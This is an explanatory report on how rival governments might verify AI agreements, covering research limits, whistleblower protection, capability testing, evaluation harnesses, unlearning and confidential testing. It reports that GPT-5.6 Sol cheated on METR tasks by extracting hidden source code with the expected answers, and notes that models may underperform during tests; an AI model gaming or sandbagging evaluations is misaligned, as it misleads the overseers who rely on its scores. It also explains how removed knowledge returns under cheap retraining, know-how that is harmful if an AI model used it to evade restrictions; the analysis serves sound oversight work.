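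Governments could keep AI systems from doing forbidden research by checking what users ask models to do or by allowing only approved models to run. They could also stop developers from creating models that are good at AI research. One proposal would limit code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score low on tests of AI research. Developers already use their models to build the next ones, so such limits would come rather late.

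Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify limits on research. Governments could introduce whistleblower schemes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work fairly simply, but most of the checks on chips still need substantial development.

### Publish the methods or keep them secret?

The MIRI draft would restrict the most dangerous research, whereas Plan A would publish almost all of it and protect only the weights and some other sensitive data. Plan A would limit the data leaving each research site to about a megabyte a second, so a terabyte of weights would take nearly 12 days to get out, even if nothing else used the connection.

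Publishing AI methods would give each government a rough idea of what a rival's covert project could know. Inspectors could then estimate what 10,000 hidden chips could achieve, though the estimate would be a minimum because a covert team might make discoveries of its own. If each side keeps its methods secret, neither can be sure how few chips would be dangerous.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a METR staff member, gives a practical reason for openness. When METR examined the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, it had to link every question to that risk in advance. Lawyers and press officers then reviewed the companies' answers, and for months only a tiny group within METR could discuss them. A friend of the writer compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.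 Under full openness, rival companies and independent scientists could check whether a developer was following the rules.

Planned Obsolescence acknowledges that, under this approach, companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. It expects governments to settle for outside auditors, which would make violations harder to spot.

The other objection is that publication helps cheats. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, the critic who wanted penalties for spreading discoveries pointed out that Google gave away the transformer and its competitors then built their success on it. He thinks most progress in AI has come from researchers sharing their discoveries, and he would allow only people with security clearance to learn new methods.

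Under his proposal, both governments could still use any breakthrough secretly. Asked whether this would be safer, the critic said it would be better than letting everyone have the method, but that he would still expect human extinction within three years. He saw secrecy mainly as a way to gain time. Daniel Kokotajlo saw some benefit in such restrictions but thought they would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. He was open to them if there was political will and someone found a way to limit the harm.

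Another participant worried that people could use newly published methods to upgrade open-weight models already on their computers. This is a serious problem because it would increase the capabilities that remain widely available after a cut, without anyone training a new frontier model. Governments could not withdraw a method after learning that it had this effect.

Plan A's authors very roughly guess that 67 per cent of progress in methods would leak under full publication, and 14 per cent if researchers had to stay inside sealed sites. What this would be worth to a covert project depends on how fast methods improve:

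| Yearly gain from better methods | Covert project's gain after three years, with publication | With sealed sites |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3-fold | 9-fold | 1.6-fold |

The table simplifies by treating the leaked share as a share of each year's proportional gain, but it does show that openness gives away much less when there is little new to publish. Governments that wanted Plan A's transparency would first have to slow research by other means. *Plan A* expresses the hope that companies will stop racing for better methods once they have to share them, but one member of the team conceded on a podcast that this would depend mostly on regulation. *Plan A* also notes that a version that limited computing power instead of methods would be easier to enforce.

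### Watching researchers and protecting them

All these plans depend on people who know what is happening inside laboratories. *The Closing Window* suggests that governments keep track of researchers and interview them regularly about their work. There are so few leading specialists that a government might find it hard to recruit them for a secret project without anyone noticing.

Interviews have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct. That would protect the researcher from foreign inspectors, but a researcher whose government was running a covert project could hardly speak freely in front of its officials. A private interview, with the researcher's chosen lawyer present, would give better evidence.

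Lie detectors would not reliably identify researchers working on covert projects. American intelligence agencies require polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Suppose inspectors test 30,000 researchers, of whom 30 work on a covert project. If the test catches 80 per cent of the guilty and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the innocent, it will flag 24 guilty people and 2,997 innocent ones. Someone who failed would be more than 99 per cent likely to be innocent. A failed test could therefore justify further questioning at most, but an employer or police force might treat it as much stronger evidence of guilt.

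Whistleblowers can do more with less intrusion. They need a secure and preferably anonymous way to report, protection from dismissal, and an incentive to take the risk. Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's scheme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For someone reporting a state project, asylum for themselves and their family may matter more than money.

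An agreement would have to protect whistleblowers in law, because many governments would regard a scientist who described a secret laboratory to foreign inspectors as a spy. Each party could promise immunity for reports to the inspectorate, though a government that was already hiding a laboratory might break that promise too. Teaching researchers what the rules forbid and where to report a breach would also help. Companies could have several employees from different departments sign regular statements that no banned work was under way, which would make it riskier for managers to lie.

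The more intrusive measures include secure offices where researchers may not bring their own phones, and software that monitors their work computers. Researchers might also have to register their plans in advance and get their results approved before publication. Scher warns that, without adequate safeguards, governments could misuse these powers for political repression and surveillance, or to suppress legitimate research. Officials could block a paper because it embarrassed them, or use the inspection system to identify dissidents.

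Advance approval is especially hard to reconcile with scientific freedom because nobody can reliably predict where a line of research will lead. A cautious official would tend to refuse work on the border between safety and capability, which may include research needed to make AI safe. The United States has long restricted nuclear weapons designs and some patent applications on security grounds, but AI researchers are used to sharing code publicly, and their techniques are also used in medicine, translation and many other fields.

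Governments could reduce the harm of surveillance by monitoring organisations and machines before individuals. A company's computing records reveal less about its employees' private lives than a search of their phones would. Closely monitoring AI systems that do research also raises fewer legal objections than closely monitoring people. Scher suggests that inspectors could need approval from an international judge, accepted by the host country, to search private property.

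Tracking would still fail if researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate. Governments could restrict travel to prevent this, but that would confine people who had broken no law. Paying specialists to do permitted work at home would be less oppressive. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union and Japan funded civilian research by former weapons scientists, partly to keep them from selling their skills abroad.

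## Testing whether a restricted model still has a capability

An agreement may let a developer keep a model if the model cannot do certain things. Under Plan A, no model may exceed a capability ceiling that the two governments set together. A narrower agreement might let a company keep selling a model after removing knowledge about dangerous viruses from it. Inspectors would have to test the model in either case.

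Inspectors learn more from a model's success in such a test than from its failure. A model that writes a working attack on a browser clearly has the ability, but a failure shows only that the model couldn't do it with the instructions, tools and time it was given. A failure is therefore stronger evidence when the inspectors have put more effort into elicitation, which means bringing out the model's best performance. A model may also perform below its ability during a test.

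If a team tries to bring out a capability and fails, the model is less likely to have it but still might, just as a search that finds no hidden data centres doesn't rule them out. Suppose a team succeeds 60 per cent of the time when a model has the capability, and inspectors start with an even chance that it does. After one failed attempt, they should lower their estimate only to 29 per cent.

Even a good score needs checking, because a model can pick the right answers without knowing the subject. WMDP-Bio, a widely used test of biology knowledge related to weapons, offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25 per cent. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly when shown only the answer choices.

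### Is it the right model?

A developer could give inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses, or change the model after the test. To detect this, inspectors can take hashes of the weights and the code that runs them during the test, and compare them with hashes taken in the data centre. But developers often modify a model between outside testing and release, and any change alters the hash, so a mismatch does not show whether the model has had a minor update or been replaced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests a secure record of every change, which inspectors could use to confirm that the model in use differs only slightly from the one they tested.

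The hash must also come from a computer that both sides trust, since a dishonest operator could report the hash of one model while running another. Some AI chips have a feature, Confidential Computing, meant to run only a program that both sides have approved and to sign the result with a key stored inside the chip. In November 2024, this feature worked on only one Nvidia H100 at a time, but a model with a trillion weights needs at least 13. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimated that a way to prove the tested and deployed models match was one to four years away.

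If the model is sold to the public, inspectors can repeat some of their tests as customers and check whether the scores match. This is cheap, but it tests only the public version.

### What the evaluator is allowed to see

A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests will fail a test of dangerous knowledge whether or not it has that knowledge. Inspectors therefore need more access than a customer has, but each additional kind of access exposes something that one side would rather protect.

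| Access | What it can reveal | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | What customers can get the model to do | The evaluator's questions |
| A version without safeguards, with its full reasoning | Abilities that refusals conceal, and how the model reached its answers | Reasoning that a rival could use to train its own model |
| Further training of a test copy | Whether a missing capability returns | The evaluator's training material |
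| The weights | How the model behaves when the evaluator alters its internal workings | The entire model |
| Training data and code | Whether the developer left a subject out or only taught the model to refuse | The developer's methods |

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access over the internet to the finished model and a "railfree" version, and let it read the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). OpenAI also supplied a guide to setting up the test software and answered questions about risk. METR did not get the weights, and it thinks investigating some worries about future models would require deep access to a company's internal systems.

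In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and press staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that were based on secret information. It warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Rival governments could not accept this arrangement, because the inspected country could veto the findings.

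### One model, very different scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. Software called a harness connects the model to the game, shows it each new screen and determines how much the model can remember. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published both scores on the same day in September 2026.

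With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, using features that OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize tried each harness with six settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
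|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter, but an evaluator who had only the Standard harness would conclude that Astra needed a lot of reasoning to play well. Setting everything to the maximum would not have found the best score either, because the highest setting was not the best one in the right-hand column. The 12 runs cost about $360,000 in total, so a thorough search for a model's best performance is expensive even on one test.

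OpenAI had found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

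OpenAI had a commercial reason to find and publish those settings, but a developer under a capability ceiling would have a reason to keep quiet about them. Inspectors could not count on the developer's help, so they would need engineers who could build a good harness themselves.

ARC Prize reasonably argues that testing models in the same plain harness makes their scores comparable. But people sometimes compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the lower figure came from the Standard harness. TNW, a technology news site, had made the same comparison itself. Two governments arguing over a capability ceiling could each quote genuine scores from different harnesses and reach opposite conclusions.

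### When the model cheats

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in these tests than any other public model METR had tried with the same harness. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with such attempts:

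| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, because the model has not done the task. But finding a hidden answer takes skill, and the parties to an agreement concerned with hacking might want to count that skill. Excluding attempts that involved cheating is not neutral either, because it removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

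METR considers none of the three figures reliable. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on the general trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment may well be right, but an inspector from a rival country would hesitate to rely on scores from the company under inspection.

### Writing a ceiling that inspectors can apply

Suppose an agreement set a ceiling of 24 hours on METR's scale. GPT-5.6 Sol would comply if cheating counted as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, but would exceed the ceiling under either other way of scoring it. The confidence interval for the 11.3-hour estimate reaches 40 hours, so if the agreement required the whole interval to lie below 24 hours, the model would not comply however METR treated the cheating. Negotiators would have to settle the harness, tools, budget, treatment of cheating and margin for error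 before anyone ran the test.

No fixed margin for poor elicitation would have been safe without also requiring inspectors to try several settings. Better settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, so a ceiling of 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 might be lowered to about 20 per cent for tests with the Standard harness. Astra would still have passed at low effort, with a score of 17.5 per cent, although it scored 98 per cent with the Provider Adapter at the same effort.

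A model can also cross the ceiling after passing the test if its owner simply writes a better harness. The weights stay the same, so checking their hash won't reveal the change. An agreement could require approval of each new harness, but customers write their own. Regular retesting with the best current methods is more practical, though a model may then lose its approval because someone else has found a better way to use it.

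Baker and colleagues add that a model might score below the agreed threshold and still pose the danger the agreement was meant to prevent. They suggest that the parties set cautious thresholds and reassess them as their understanding improves.

If a model unexpectedly succeeds at a dangerous task, the parties therefore have good reason to lower a limit at once, but repeated failures give them much weaker grounds for raising it. The MIRI draft is less exposed to this problem because its limits on compute apply whatever the tests find. Plan A depends far more on elicitation because the two governments would use evidence about capability to decide when development could continue.

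### Removing knowledge from a model

A developer would lose less by removing a model's knowledge of one dangerous subject than by giving up the whole model. But the developer can retrain the model after inspectors leave, so the inspectors need to know how easily the knowledge comes back. Researchers study this by retraining a model on relevant text after the knowledge has been removed, until it does as well as a model that never had it removed.

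If a restricted model regains a capability after retraining, it may have kept the knowledge all along, or the retraining may have taught it again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a test that helps distinguish the two. Researchers try to remove two sets of facts from a model, retrain it on one set and ask it about the other. If it answers correctly, the knowledge was probably still in the weights, because the retraining did not supply it. The paper cites a 2024 study in which leading unlearning methods allowed recovery rates above 88 per cent. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it.

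Unlearning methods modify a model after it has been trained. One of the best known, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal representation of the subject towards random noise. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested RMU and two other methods on a model with seven billion weights. After 200 steps of retraining, with eight examples per step, the model regained nearly all of its performance on WMDP-Bio.

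Developers can instead leave the subject out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed between 8 and 9 per cent of the documents. The models kept their other abilities and resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

Some newer methods do more than filter training data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, directed what a small model learned about biology into a dedicated set of weights, then erased those weights. The model needed about 6 per cent more compute to learn everything else equally well. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and trained the model against some of them, taking one such step after every 50 ordinary training steps. They used medicine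 as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The table shows how many tokens of retraining each model needed to predict text on the subject as well as an untreated model.

| Experiment | Unlearning with RMU | Filtered training data | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million weights | 13 million | 85–92 million | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1.03 billion weights | 0.15 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million |

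Every method in the table eventually failed. Glarou and Jaggi's method lasted 20 times as long as filtering, but it still failed after 2.09 million tokens, which is only about as much text as 20 novels. Their RMU result looks better than filtering partly because they applied RMU to a model they had already trained on filtered data. In a separate experiment with models of up to 1.8 billion weights, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Undoing this took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU.

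Ordinary filtering failed after 100,000 tokens in one experiment and withstood 300 million in another. The experiments used different models, texts and measures. O'Brien and colleagues asked models questions about biology, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted the words of medical articles. A model may learn how such articles are written long before it learns much medicine. Inspectors should therefore test what a model can do with the subject, not just how well it predicts the text.

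### What removal could contribute to an agreement

Filtering training data helps only with models that developers have yet to train. For a model that already exists when an agreement begins, the only options are training a replacement or unlearning, which is the least durable method. A promise to remove a capability from existing models would therefore be easy to break.

A removed capability might also return by accident. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia text and found that a leading safeguard applied after training quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data still lacked the filtered-out knowledge. A company that updated its product for an innocent reason could therefore restore a capability it had promised to remove. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* suggests that a developer could repeat the removal after each update with little computation.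 This would help an honest company, provided that nobody else had the weights.

A dishonest company would need little compute to reverse a restriction. Glarou and Jaggi tested models of four sizes, which recovered after retraining on 0.01 to 0.02 per cent as many tokens as in their original training. The largest needed 0.01 per cent. If that figure held for a frontier model trained for 90 days on 100,000 chips, the restriction could be reversed in 13 minutes on the same chips. Sixteen H100s would take about eight weeks, if the company could fit the retraining into their memory by adjusting only a small set of added weights. The retraining would use about 3 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's limit on further training of older models, though the company would need the inspectors' approval.

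Nobody has shown that results from models this small apply to frontier models or to truly dangerous subjects. Still, negotiators should not assume that removal would give them months of warning.

Removing knowledge from a model's weights also doesn't stop the model from using that knowledge when a user or tool supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, much as a search tool might, and the models used it well. Another safeguard prevented this, but no safeguard they tested withstood retraining combined with supplied passages. Inspectors should therefore test a model with the tools and documents that a user could give it.

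Some capabilities may be too broad to remove from a model by filtering its training data. A developer can filter out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a useful model. But skill at AI research draws on programming, mathematics and general reasoning, so removing the relevant material would weaken much of what customers pay for.

### Tests between rival states

Inspectors from one state could test another's model inside a sealed computer as follows:

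1. Both sides examine the program that will run the test.
2. The developer loads the encrypted weights, and the inspectors load their encrypted questions.
3. The computer runs the test and releases only a pass or fail, with a hash of the model.
4. Inspectors check the hash against the model that the declared data centres are running.

This would protect both sides' secrets well. A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits of information, while a model with a trillion one-byte weights contains eight trillion. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this kind of confidential testing with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. But everyone involved was cooperating, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether the hardware would withstand a hostile government.

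The larger difficulty is that a fixed program cannot do much elicitation. METR could compare its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol because it could examine how the model had solved the tasks. A program that released only a verdict would have applied whichever rule it was written with, and outsiders would not have learned that the result depended on that rule.

For tests that need improvisation, *Mechanisms to Verify* proposes letting inspectors work in a data centre that both sides trust, where they could also retrain the model. The inspectors would see far more, so the developer would have to trust them or restrict what they took out. The two sides might eventually build an AI evaluator that could experiment freely inside the data centre and report only its conclusions. They would need to be sure that neither side had tampered with it. For very advanced AI, according to the paper, it may be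 impossible to prove that a test has brought out everything a model can do.

If retraining during a test restores the removed capability, the inspectors have created a model that the agreement forbids, and one smuggled copy would be enough to spread it. They should therefore retrain models only on sealed machines that can release nothing larger than the test result.
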